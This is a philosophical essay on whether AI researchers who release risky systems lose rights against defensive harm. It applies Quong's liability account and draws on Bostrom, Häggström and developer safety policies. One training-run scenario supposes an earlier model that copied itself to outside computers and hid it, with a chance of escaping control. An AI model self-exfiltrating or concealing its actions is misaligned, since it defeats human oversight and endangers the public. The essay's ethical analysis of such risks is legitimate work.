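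Quong ignores attitudes because victims can't read minds. This reason works well for the bluffer, whose victim can see the gun. It works less well for AI researchers, because the people their systems endanger usually can't see the researchers' beliefs or test results. An investigator with access to the company's files could discover both. A message in which the researcher wrote that he expected thousands of deaths would be at least as easy to check as the evidence Quong relies on.

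A researcher who is merely indifferent to risk is a different case. Suppose she reads the results, correctly puts the risk at one in a million and releases the system, but would also have released it at a risk of 5 percent. Her indifference is a serious fault of character, but she did what a conscientious colleague would have done. Her act was permissible on both her evidence and her beliefs, so Burri would not hold her liable. Holding her liable for what she would have done in other circumstances seems unfair, and Quong is right to ignore her attitude in this case.

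If the researcher instead doesn't care enough to open the test reports, then as far as she knows, nobody has tested the system. Releasing it is therefore impermissible on the evidence she has, and Quong could hold her liable without appealing to her motives.

The researcher who expects thousands of deaths can't be dealt with in this way, because he has read the reports. Since he isn't liable on Quong's account, he may also keep the right to fight back, and the prerogative that Quong grants the careful driver might let him use force against the people his system is about to kill. Quong could avoid this result by adding a clause that also makes people liable if they do what they believe would be permissible only if others lacked rights. The careful researcher would still not be liable, since she believed what her evidence supported. But Quong would have to give up the idea that liability never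 depends on what is in someone's mind.

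## The researcher who ignores strong warnings

Suppose instead that a researcher has strong evidence that his system could kill a great many people. He can't point to any benefit that might outweigh the danger, and he goes ahead anyway. If any AI builder is liable to defensive harm, it seems he must be. But Quong's definition doesn't plainly cover him. Clause (a) applies when the act's permissibility on the evidence depends on somebody's lacking a right, and this act isn't permissible on the evidence at all.

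An account that holds a blameless householder liable for an understandable mistake should also cover someone who ignores a warning. Quong recognises that impermissible acts need separate treatment, and he addresses them with the example of a reckless driver.

### The reckless driver

A man drives much too fast to get to the cinema and puts a pedestrian at risk. Quong's argument, in a passage that Christie quotes, has three steps:

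1. Reckless driving is impermissible on the evidence because it imposes an unacceptable risk on people who are not liable to bear the harm.
2. It could therefore be permissible only if the pedestrian were liable to the harm.
3. So if the pedestrian is not liable and the car does threaten her, the driver ought to be liable.

The careful driver can justify her trip while granting pedestrians all their rights, but the reckless driver can't, because saving ten minutes on the way to a film doesn't justify a serious risk to someone's life. He may never have thought about the pedestrian, but his driving could be justified only if her safety didn't count.

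A researcher who ignores a strong warning seems to be in the same position. People who have done nothing to lose their rights will bear the risk, and nothing he expects to gain could justify it. So his act could be permissible only if those people lacked a right against the danger, and he is liable if the danger becomes real. This argument depends on the word "only" in the second step, which Christie disputes.

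### Three reasons for diverting a trolley

Christie gives three versions of the overlooked obstacle case. In each, Albert diverts the trolley onto the side-track and kills Betty, although he could have seen that the obstacle would have stopped the trolley before it reached the five.

In the first version, Albert carelessly believes that the five will die unless he acts. In the second, he believes without good reason that Betty is liable to be killed. In the third, he believes he has no justification at all, but he hates Betty and wants her dead. The facts and the available evidence are the same in all three versions, so diverting the trolley is impermissible on the evidence in each.

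Quong needs to say that diverting the trolley could have been permissible only if Betty had lacked her rights. That seems false, because it could also have been permissible if the track had been clear and the five really had been in danger. Albert would then have had a lesser-evil justification, and Betty would have kept all her rights. Christie adds that Albert might have had an agent-relative permission, or even a duty, to divert the trolley if doing so would have saved the five without seriously harming Betty. He notes that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff independently made a similar point. If they are right, Albert doesn't satisfy clause (a) in any version, and on Quong's account he keeps his rights even when he is simply committing murder.

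The reckless driver avoids liability in the same way. Speeding might be permissible if a passenger were bleeding to death, even though pedestrians would keep all their rights.

Quong offers the argument as a description of "paradigmatic" cases of liability, so a defender could say that the trolley cases are unusual. Christie replies that Quong would then have to explain which cases are paradigmatic and what the account implies about the rest. He also expects the reply that we should ignore stories in which the five are in danger, because the facts were different. He answers that a story in which the pedestrian is liable also changes the facts, since in the original she has done nothing to become liable. If Quong may change the facts in one way, Christie sees no principled reason why a critic may not change them in another.

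The objection applies beyond trolley cases, because almost any harmful act would be justified in some imaginable emergency. Even a jealous man who sets out to murder his rival could have acted permissibly if shooting the rival had been the only way to stop an explosion. So if clause (a) required that no change of circumstances could justify the act except the victim's losing a right, hardly anyone who acted impermissibly would be liable. Quong clearly thinks murderers are liable, so either his definition fails in the easiest cases or it contains an unstated limit on which changes of circumstance count.

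### Holding the evidence fixed

Quong states such a limit in the method he applies to Mistaken Attacker, where we remove only the evidence of liability and "hold constant the other facts of the case". We can use the same limit to repair his treatment of impermissible acts. The reckless driver and the researcher had no evidence of liability to remove, but we can still hold everything else constant, including the agent's evidence about the dangers and benefits of the act. We then ask whether that evidence justifies imposing the risk on people who have all their normal rights. If it doesn't, the agent is acting as if those people lacked a right.

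This fixed-evidence test is an inference from Quong's method, and he may prefer a different defence. He replies to Christie in his 2023 article.

The test gives the expected verdict that Albert is liable in all three versions, whatever he believed. His evidence included a visible obstacle that would stop the trolley, so diverting it would save nobody and kill Betty. He had no lesser-evil justification because there was no greater harm to prevent, and no prerogative to protect his own life because it was not in danger. So nothing in his evidence justified killing someone with ordinary rights. The reckless driver likewise lacks the justification that a driver with a dying passenger would have, because he had no passenger.

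Christie's complaint about arbitrariness still needs an answer. He is right that the story has to change before the pedestrian could be *liable*. She would have to be endangering somebody, and running her over would have to be a way of stopping her, which would alter what the speeding achieves. Quong's second step is careless on this point. But clause (a) concerns only whether somebody lacks a *right*, which is a wider condition than liability. The pedestrian might lack the right because she had agreed to take part in a dangerous film stunt. Her consent would affect her rights without changing the driver's speed, the state of the road or the value of reaching the cinema on time.

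So there is a principled reason to vary only the victim's rights. Because the account is about whether an agent respects other people's rights given the situation the evidence indicates, a lesser-evil justification that would exist in some other situation is irrelevant.

The test is whether the evidence justifies the risk while everyone keeps their rights. It would be a mistake to ask instead whether the act would become permissible if the victims lost their rights. Diverting a trolley onto Betty for no purpose would probably be wrong even if she had consented, because it would waste a life.

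The repair doesn't help with the malicious Albert whose evidence did indicate that five people were about to die. His evidence justified what he did, so he still escapes liability even though he didn't care about that justification. The repair answers Christie's first group of cases but not the second.

### What the repair costs

Once we apply the fixed-evidence test, the idea of acting "as if" people lacked rights explains much less. A person who imposes an unjustified risk on others violates their rights, and saying that he acted as if they had none adds little to the fact that he had no adequate justification. The idea matters only in cases such as Mistaken Attacker, where the evidence permits the act. Lang already thinks the "as if" condition lacks a good moral rationale, and he could add that it is redundant in the cases where the verdict is most secure.

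The condition isn't entirely redundant, because some acts are wrong for reasons unrelated to the people they endanger. Suppose a researcher trains a small, well-tested model on computers that she had promised to a colleague for the week. Breaking the promise is wrong, but the risk to the public is tiny and the model is useful. The model then threatens several lives through a freak accident. She is not liable on the fixed-evidence test, because her evidence justified the risk to the public even though it didn't justify what she did to her colleague.

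This counts in favour of Quong's account. Burri's subjective impermissibility account, applied literally, would make the researcher liable to people she had treated properly, because her act was impermissible and went on to threaten unjustified harm. Burri could avoid this by requiring that the act be impermissible *because* of the risk. Her account and Quong's would then agree about nearly everyone who acts against the evidence and disagree mainly about people who act on misleading evidence, such as the resident.

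### Two training runs

A company is preparing to train a new model that writes software. In tests, an earlier version twice copied itself to outside computers and hid that it had done so. The company's safety team and an outside laboratory both conclude that the new model has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping control and causing a disaster that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. The warning is strong because it comes with test records that anyone on the project can inspect, and the outside laboratory gains nothing by giving it. A three-month delay to rebuild the safeguards would cut the chance to 1 in a million. The lead researcher has all this information but starts the run on schedule so that customers will get a better programming tool three months sooner.

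The expected number of deaths is 8 million if the run starts now and 800 if it starts after the delay. Starting now gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, nearly seven times the risk from a year of road traffic. Getting to use a programming tool three months earlier can't justify that risk, whether we assess it by each person's chance of dying or by the expected total.

A critic in Christie's position could rightly say that the run would have been permissible if it had been the only way to prevent a worse disaster, but the researcher has no evidence of such a disaster. Given his evidence, he has no lesser-evil justification, because starting now makes things worse on average. The prerogative to protect his own life doesn't apply, because a delay wouldn't endanger him. The argument that makes careful driving permissible doesn't apply either. As with careful driving, the harm would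 be a side effect and the risk falls on everybody, but the benefit is far too small to make the risk acceptable. His evidence could not justify the run to people who have their normal rights, so his act satisfies clause (a) on the repaired reading.

Clause (b) requires that those people really have a right against the run. On Quong's theory, they do if they can reasonably demand that the researcher wait. This demand is highly reasonable because the activity is not urgent, he would lose little by waiting, he had plenty of opportunity to wait, and they can't get out of the way. If the system then threatens them, clause (c) is true and he is liable to some defensive harm. When a training run becomes a threat and how much harm he is liable to are separate questions.

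In a variation on this case, an epidemic is spreading, and the evidence shows that it will kill 80 million people within three months unless somebody finds a treatment. Earlier tests give good reason to believe that the new model could design one within weeks, and no existing system or laboratory can do it in time. The danger from the model and the warning about it are unchanged.

| | Programming run | Epidemic run |
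|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster if the run starts now | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths from the model if the run starts now | 8 million | 8 million |
| Expected deaths from the model after a three-month delay | 800 | 800 |
| Deaths from the epidemic during the delay | None | 80 million |
| Does the evidence justify starting now? | No | Yes |
| Is the researcher liable if the model escapes? | Yes | No |

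Starting now would prevent ten times as many deaths as it is expected to cause. If the epidemic threatens everybody equally, starting now is also better for each individual, because waiting would expose them to a 1 in 100 chance of death instead of 1 in 1,000. The justification doesn't require anyone to lack a right. So if the model escapes, the researcher isn't liable on Quong's account, although 800 million people may die.

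The size of the benefit matters because a lesser-evil justification requires the act to prevent *substantially* greater harm. If the epidemic would kill only 10 million people, starting now would still save slightly more lives on average than it would take. The usual trolley case, in which one person dies to save five, would correspond to an epidemic that kills 40 million. Somewhere between those numbers the justification fails, and the verdict on the researcher changes. The justification would also fail if an older, safer model could design the treatment. Researchers who claim that their work has benefits on this scale therefore need evidence, not just the ability to imagine such benefits.

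The balance covers only what this act risks and what it could achieve, so it wouldn't help the researcher in the programming run if his earlier systems had saved many lives. In a supporting example from Burri, a stranger picks a fight with a woman planting vegetables and finally charges at her with his fists raised. Even if she has done terrible things and deserves bad luck more than he does, he still loses some of his rights by attacking her. Liability depends on what people do to one another on a particular occasion, so a good record doesn't give anyone permission to impose an unjustified risk.

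### Benefits that nobody knew about

The evidence can also be wrong in the researcher's favour. Suppose Albert can see the obstacle on the track, but it is rotten inside and would not have stopped the trolley. He diverts the trolley because he hates Betty, and by luck he saves five people.

The responsibility account, as Burri describes it, makes people liable only for threats of harm that the facts don't justify. Killing Betty was the lesser evil on the facts, so Albert is not liable on that account. He seems to be liable on Quong's account, which makes rights depend partly on evidence, because on Albert's evidence Betty could reasonably demand that he leave the switch alone.

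Many people will find Quong's verdict more natural here, since Albert was trying to commit murder. Even so, a passer-by who knew that the obstacle was rotten should not stop Albert, because then the five would die. Likewise, if the programming run unexpectedly led to a cure for a disease, the cure would not restore the researcher's rights, but it might give other people a reason not to interfere.

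### Not reading, not believing, not caring

People ignore warnings in different ways. Suppose three lead researchers at different companies each receive the same report before starting the same programming run. Nadia sees that the report concerns her model's safety and never opens it. Owen reads it and decides that the testers are alarmists, though he has no reason to think so and finds no error in their work. Petra reads it, accepts that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, and starts the run to meet her deadline.

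All three are liable on the fixed-evidence test if the system threatens people. Petra's case is straightforward. Owen is liable despite believing that the risk is negligible, just as the resident was liable despite his baseless belief that the man at the door was on drugs. Nadia could have learned the figure of 1 in 100 in a few minutes, and she knew that she hadn't checked, as anyone who skips a safety test does.

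The rival accounts mostly agree. The responsibility account holds all three liable because each knowingly chose a risky activity, and Burri's account does too, because each acted impermissibly given the evidence. The culpability account is harder to apply because culpability can be defined in more than one way. Christie treats careless Albert as culpable for failing to check the track. But when discussing the father under duress, he proposed a narrower definition, on which people are culpable only if they knowingly do what they believe is wrong. Careless Albert doesn't fit that definition, since he thinks he is saving five lives. Christie could say that Albert had already knowingly done wrong when he chose not to look. On that view Nadia would also be culpable if she realised she ought to read the report, but Owen would not, since he read it and is sincerely sure that it is mistaken.

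| Account | Nadia, who never reads the report | Owen, who dismisses it | Petra, who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status, with the evidence held fixed | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Subjective impermissibility (Burri) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Culpability, if negligence counts | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Culpability, if only knowing wrongdoing counts | Liable if she knew she ought to read it | Not liable | Liable |

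Owen's case favours Quong over the narrow version of the culpability account. On that version, a researcher too arrogant to doubt himself would keep all his rights, while a colleague honest enough to admit the danger would lose some of hers. Quong's standard doesn't reward self-deception in this way. Owen had the figures and the test records, and the people at risk could reasonably demand that he respond to that evidence as a competent researcher would.

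It may still seem wrong to put the three together, because Petra's conduct is worse. She knows she is putting other people at risk, whereas Nadia might have stopped if she had opened the report. Quong describes the culpability account as counting negligent people as fully culpable, but Christie suggests that they may be less culpable than people who pose the same threat intentionally. Petra doesn't intend any deaths, but she foresees the risk, so by similar reasoning she seems more to blame than Nadia.

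However, people can differ in how much they are to blame without differing in whether they have lost a right. Everyone at risk could demand that Nadia, Owen and Petra wait three months, and waiting would have been the same small burden for each of them. None of them can offer the resident's excuse that he did what his evidence supported. So it is reasonable for the account to treat them alike on whether they are liable. It would be a defect if the account also had to treat them alike on how much force is proportionate, but clause (a) doesn't settle that.

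Nadia should be treated differently if the warning never reached her, or if it was one of hundreds of routine reports with nothing to mark it as important. Finding it might then take more than reasonable effort, and her case would be closer to that of the engineer whose managers hide results. No sharp line separates these situations, but the account has to give a yes or no answer in each.

This matters to outsiders, who may not be able to tell which situation they face. Christie describes a similar problem with a character called Evil Twin, who knows that his brother is at large and that the authorities have warned the neighbourhood. When Evil Twin turns up at the resident's door, he looks exactly like the innocent twin. Quong's account can distinguish the two by their evidence, since only Evil Twin had reason to know that he would seem dangerous. But the resident can't see that difference,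 which Christie says leaves him in "radical uncertainty".

Similarly, two researchers might start identical runs when only one of them has received the safety report. Suppose an outsider wrongly assumes that the other received it too, and harms her because he thinks she has lost her rights. On Quong's account, he treats an innocent person as if she lacked a right that she has, and may become liable himself. That wouldn't follow if his evidence supported a lesser-evil justification for the same harm, because such a justification doesn't depend on her having lost her rights.

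## Researchers who accept the risk for benefits, rivalry or presumed consent

Petra accepted a 1 in 100 chance of disaster to meet a deadline. Many people who build advanced AI also accept a serious risk, but they offer better reasons than hers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Häggström concludes that ignorance of the danger can't explain why the leading companies continue.

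On Quong's account, it matters whether a builder's justification could succeed while everyone at risk keeps their normal rights, or only if those people have waived their rights, lost them or never had them. This matters most for builders who are reasonable but wrong. A builder who is reasonably wrong about an AI system's benefits can keep all their own rights, but one who is reasonably wrong about other people's rights becomes liable, as the resident in Mistaken Attacker does.

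The verdicts below are inferences from Quong's clauses and the fixed-evidence test. They concern kinds of justification, regardless of who offers them, and apply only if the system later threatens people.

### Everyone will benefit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting whether it believes the risks of its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that a chance of human extinction below 2 percent would not be a good enough reason to halt AI development, because AI might save us from other dangers.

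But benefits to the world may not reach each person at risk. Quong's defence of careful driving depends on everybody gaining from it, including people without cars. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a simple way to check who would gain from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom, a philosopher, assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch lengthens the average life when:

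(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. The same calculation gives other people very different limits.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Highest risk at which launching lengthens their expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, very large gain | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
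| Average person, small gain | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Elderly person, small gain | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| Child, small gain | 65 | 85 | 24% |
| Person whom the benefits never reach | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The first two rows are Bostrom's examples. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others. He leaves the second point aside because his paper is about timing, but it matters a lot on Quong's account. A person in the last row bears the same risk as everybody else but gets none of the benefits. She could reasonably demand that the builders stop, or at least that they first guarantee her a share.

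The people at risk also cannot opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which strengthens their claim under Quong's Revised Harm Thesis.

Even if the benefits of superintelligence would reach everybody, the fact that a large risk is good for someone doesn't by itself permit other people to impose it on her. Bostrom says that developing superintelligence is "more like undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like playing Russian roulette. The comparison helps to explain why somebody might rationally take a large risk. But a competent patient may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her.

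Careful drivers don't need anyone's consent because the risk they impose is tiny. A one-in-a-million risk from a widely useful AI system is plausibly similar, but a 5 percent risk of death is much more like surgery, which requires consent. Somewhere in between, the benefits to the people at risk stop being enough to justify the risk. A builder who goes beyond that point must also claim either that those people have agreed or that the risk is necessary to save others.

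Aaronson's limit applied to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against accepting a 2 percent risk separately for each new model, because humanity would probably die out within a few dozen releases.

A researcher who has good evidence that the risk is tiny and the benefits will be widely shared isn't liable even if the evidence is wrong, just like the researcher whose medicine-designing system went wrong. A researcher whose evidence shows that the risk is large, or that the benefits will go mostly to his own company, is liable because he can't justify the risk to people with normal rights.

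### Delay costs lives

A researcher might instead argue that other people will die if she waits. This is a lesser-evil claim, so it doesn't require the people at risk to benefit or consent. But she must show that going ahead would prevent substantially greater harm than it risks.

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. With a world population of 8 billion, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, more than a year's deaths from all causes. The 97 percent figure is based on a choice between building a system now and never building it, but few researchers face that choice. Most could build it later and more safely, so we should ask how much the delay would reduce the risk.

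| Reduction in the chance of killing everyone if researchers wait a year | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Share of the year's 62 million deaths that AI would have to prevent to match this | Share it would have to prevent to save five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 13% | 65% |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | Impossible | Impossible |

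Even if superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, waiting a year would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In the usual trolley case, diverting the trolley saves five people for each one it kills. If that ratio is the standard, the lesser-evil justification for refusing to wait fails once a year's delay would cut the risk by more than about 0.16 points. The prospect of 1,400-year lives makes little difference, because people who die during the delay and people killed in a catastrophe would both lose those extra years.

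Bostrom's own model is more favourable to an early launch. In its simplest version, if the risk starts at 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points a year. The threshold is that high because the model gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it also implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number implied by his own daily figure. Using the actual death rate lowers the threshold to about 0.6 points. The constant rate is less misleading for delays of several decades, because people alive today will grow old in that time.

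Bostrom also develops more detailed models, in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In many of these, the best choice is a pause of a few months or years at that stage. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. So his paper gives little support to a researcher who refuses a short delay that would make a finished system much safer.

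Another weakness of the lesser-evil claim is that some of what superintelligence promises looks more like a benefit than the prevention of harm. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill Betty unless a bystander stops it, but the trolley is carrying a drug that would let five healthy people live to 120 instead of 80. Letting the trolley run seems much harder to justify than it would be if the five were children who would die tonight without the drug. Curing cancer in young people clearly prevents harm, but extending everybody's life to 1,400 years is more like delivering the longevity drug.

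Bostrom would reply that extra years don't lose their value at 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives. But a person can value extra centuries without having a strong enough claim to them to justify killing someone else.

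In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to the paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts years of life and largely ignores what people want. He expects the average person to reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. This is only a guess, but Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them.

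A lesser-evil justification can succeed even if the people at risk object, so their reluctance doesn't directly refute it. But their reluctance suggests that people don't regard missing out on extra centuries of life as a harm comparable to being killed. If so, a delay would seriously harm fewer than 62 million people a year.

Häggström also objects that the paper considers only people alive today, although many of them care about future generations. This omission matters to the overall ethics of the decision, but it matters less to liability on Quong's account, because people who will never exist have no rights that a builder could threaten.

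The argument that delay would lead to deaths can therefore succeed, as it did for the epidemic run, but only if waiting would make the system little safer and the system would probably prevent many deaths. A researcher who has good evidence for both conditions isn't liable if that evidence turns out to be misleading, but she is liable if she only assumes that AI will cure disease and ignores how much a delay would reduce the danger.

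### Someone less careful will build it

Anthropic's first safety policy, adopted in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. According to Firstpost, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi criticises the change and says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to move ahead when that would be dangerous.

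A builder who argues this way may claim either that his work makes no difference, because somebody else would create the same danger, or that it makes people safer, because it keeps a more dangerous builder from taking the lead.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. George may reduce the danger by taking the job and working slowly, but if he does exactly what the other man would have done, he can say only that the result would have been the same without him.

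That isn't enough to justify what he does. Suppose two gunmen are hunting the same man, and one shoots him, knowing that the other would have done so a minute later. The victim still had a right not to be shot by the first gunman. Otherwise, each gunman could use the other's bad intentions as an excuse, and the victim would have no right against either. Likewise, if ten companies are all building a system that might kill everyone, none can excuse itself by pointing to the other nine.

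The no-difference claim fails even if its prediction about rivals is correct, because it justifies a serious risk only if the people at risk lack a right against this particular builder. A defender could appeal to Quong's theory of rights and say that nobody can reasonably demand a pointless sacrifice, so perhaps the people at risk can't demand a researcher's resignation if it would protect no one. But they are demanding that he not endanger them, and the reason his compliance wouldn't protect them is that others are ready to wrong them too. It would be strange if people lost a right against one person because several others were also willing to violate it.

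Researchers' claim to make people safer is different, because it doesn't require anybody to lack a right. Suppose a sober passenger takes the wheel of a bus from a drunk driver. She might crash too, but everyone on the road is in less danger. She isn't sacrificing anyone for the sake of others, so she may not need to reduce the danger by as much as a lesser-evil justification usually requires.

However, the passenger replaces the drunk driver, whereas a careful AI company may only add a second vehicle to the road. Suppose a careful company's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 15 percent chance. If the careful company enters the race and the rival builds its system anyway, the combined risk, assuming the two risks are independent, is:

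1 − (0.95 × 0.85) = 19.25 percent

This is worse than the 15 percent risk from the rival alone. To reduce the danger by entering, the careful company would need about a 30 percent chance of preventing the rival's dangerous system, for example by developing safety methods that the rival adopts. If competition also made the rival hurry, raising its risk to 20 percent, the same 30 percent chance would leave an overall risk of about 18 percent, so entering would still make things worse.

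A builder must also have good evidence that he is more careful than his rivals. Häggström describes how distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. These suspicions may all have been justified, but not every company can be the most careful. A researcher should treat his company's opinion of its own carefulness with the same caution as its other self-assessments.

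Rivalry also justifies only as much haste as is needed to keep a careless rival from getting ahead. Bostrom discusses a leading developer that uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions, ending the pause by the time a competitor catches up. He thinks current leads are only a few months, but in the programming run, a three-month delay removed nearly all the danger.

Anthropic concedes in its policy that a situation where one company pauses while careless developers race ahead "has not yet arisen". The argument is therefore partly a forecast, and the evidence for it can change. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow AI development without government involvement. By September, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of four leading companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help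 build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter and later paused some training, and some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the pauses.

This is evidence that rivals may be willing to pause too, though not that every rival would. Bostrom warns that a pause might move the work to less scrupulous developers or secret programmes. But a researcher who justified his work in October 2026 by pointing to reckless rivals had to consider whether those particular rivals were still racing.

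Häggström thinks the belief that someone else would build risky AI anyway helps to explain the race but doesn't automatically excuse it. He compares companies that act on this belief to players who always betray their partners in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. His criticism applies to builders who say they make no difference. But a builder who has good evidence that he is making everyone safer isn't betraying the people at risk, and he isn't liable on Quong's account even if his forecast turns out to be wrong.

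### People have accepted the risk

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, investors pay for new ones, and voters elect governments that permit them. A builder might conclude from this that the public has accepted the risk. Unlike the claims about benefits and delay, this would mean that the people at risk have waived a right.

Using a product is weak evidence of such a waiver. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe agrees at most to the ordinary risks of using it. She hasn't agreed that the company may risk her life by training a more powerful system, and she can't agree on behalf of a neighbour who has never used a chatbot. Similarly, investors can accept a risk to their own money but not to other people's lives.

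Elections are better evidence of consent, because they give everyone a say. Häggström discusses why informed consent, in which each patient understands and agrees to a treatment, is hard to extend to projects that affect everyone. Almost no large project could go ahead if each person could veto it. But without a veto people can't opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is wrong to speak of informed consent.

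Häggström therefore asks for democratic approval through elections in which AI's danger is a central issue and voters are well informed. He says no such election has taken place. In his reply to Bostrom, he proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. A single country's election would fall far short of that. The United States, for example, has only about 4 percent of the world's people.

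A majority vote to accept the risk wouldn't waive the rights of those who voted against it. Still, people may have less reason to complain about a risk that they and everyone else had a fair chance to reject. On Quong's theory, a fair vote might make it unreasonable to demand that builders stop, and then the people at risk would have no right against the work. But a builder who relied on a rigged vote, or one that never took place, would again be mistaken about other people's rights.

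Suppose the evidence of consent is excellent but misleading. A company plans to test an AI system that will control medical equipment in a remote town. The trial is too dangerous to justify without the participants' consent. A reputable agency sends the company 10,000 signed consent forms, and independent auditors confirm them. No one at the company knows that the agency forged half the signatures. The researcher in charge starts the trial, and the system is about to kill people who never signed.

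The evidence permits the researcher to start the trial only because it indicates that the participants have waived their right not to face this danger. Without that evidence, starting the trial would be impermissible, so clause (a) is true. Half the participants never waived the right, so clause (b) is true of them, and the system now threatens them. Like the resident, the researcher is liable although she has done nothing blameworthy.

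Next, suppose a second researcher has convincing but false evidence that an equally dangerous trial will stop an epidemic that would otherwise kill far more people, and he runs it without consent forms. He isn't liable, because his justification doesn't depend on anyone lacking a right. Both researchers are blameless and about to kill innocent people, but only the first loses any of her rights, even though she took care to obtain consent and he overrode other people's rights.

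This resembles the problem of the two demolition crews, but Quong can give a better answer here by appealing to people's control over their own rights. That appeal was weak for forfeiture, because people don't usually forfeit their rights in order to control their lives. Consent, however, is meant to let people decide what others may do to them, and a person would no longer have that choice if forged forms could remove her right. This supports the claim that the participants keep their rights, but it is less clear why the blameless researcher should lose hers.

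A builder could also say that people *would* consent if they understood the benefits. Doctors presume consent when they treat an unconscious patient because they can't ask her, but builders can ask the public. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a majority in the West would like to slow the race towards superintelligence. Hypothetical consent also doesn't waive anyone's rights. It is better understood as a claim that the risk is reasonable, which again depends on who benefits and by how much.

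### Some people's claims count for less

None of the people quoted above argues that some lives matter less than others, but a builder could assume this without saying so by leaving certain people out of the calculation. Christie quotes Quong as saying that liable people include those who act as if others have "less stringent rights", so a builder could be liable without treating the people left out as having no rights at all.

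Suppose a military AI system would protect a country of 300 million people from a war that has a 1 percent chance of killing each of them. It would also have a 0.5 percent chance of killing each of the 1.4 billion people in a rival country. On average, the system would save 3 million people and kill 7 million. The builders could justify it by its expected effects only if a foreign life counted for less than about 43 percent of a domestic one. That justification therefore depends on the rival's citizens having weaker rights than other people.

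The builders might reply that governments have special duties to their own citizens, as parents do to their children. These duties can justify giving more help to one's own people. A father may feed his daughter before a stranger's child, but he may not run over the stranger's child to get his daughter to school on time. Likewise, a government may spend more on protecting its own citizens, but that does not entitle it to value foreigners' lives less when it endangers them.

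Another version of the argument is that people in the rival country have forfeited their rights by threatening to attack. This could be true of the leaders who planned an attack and some of the people carrying it out. If the system endangered only them, clause (b) would be false and its builders wouldn't be liable. But the whole population can't have forfeited its rights, because it includes children and opponents of the government.

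People can also make different mistakes in the two versions. Intelligence reports may give a builder excellent but misleading evidence that the people in a particular building are about to launch missiles. He is then in the same position as the duped soldiers, and on Quong's account he is liable but not to blame.

A builder who thinks foreigners' lives matter less has made a moral mistake, not a factual one. Even if everyone around him has always taught him this, it doesn't make his act permissible on the evidence, because that depends on the correct moral principles applied to the facts his evidence supports. The case is therefore more like reckless driving than Mistaken Attacker, and he is liable if his act can't be justified when everyone's rights have their normal weight. He may be less blameworthy because of his upbringing, but that doesn't remove his liability.

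A builder's contempt for foreigners doesn't by itself make him liable, however. If his system would be justified even with everyone's claims counted equally, he keeps his rights, for the same reason that Christie's malicious Albert does.

### Combining the justifications

Builders often give several reasons at once. A researcher might believe that her system will save lives, that a careless rival is close behind, and that the public approves. To apply the account, we should set aside any evidence that the people at risk have waived, lost or never had a right, and then judge the remaining reasons together. If they justify the risk, she isn't liable, even if her belief about public approval is false. If they justify it only when combined with public approval, her justification depends on a waiver, and she is liable if nobody gave one.

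In the table, a justification is sound if its claims are true and justify the risk. It is reasonable but false if it would have been sound if the facts had been as the evidence indicated, and unreasonable if the evidence didn't support it.

| Justification | What it assumes about the people at risk | Sound | Reasonable but false | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from a small risk | They keep their rights but can't reasonably demand that the work stop | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
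| Delay costs lives | They keep their rights, which the lesser evil overrides | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
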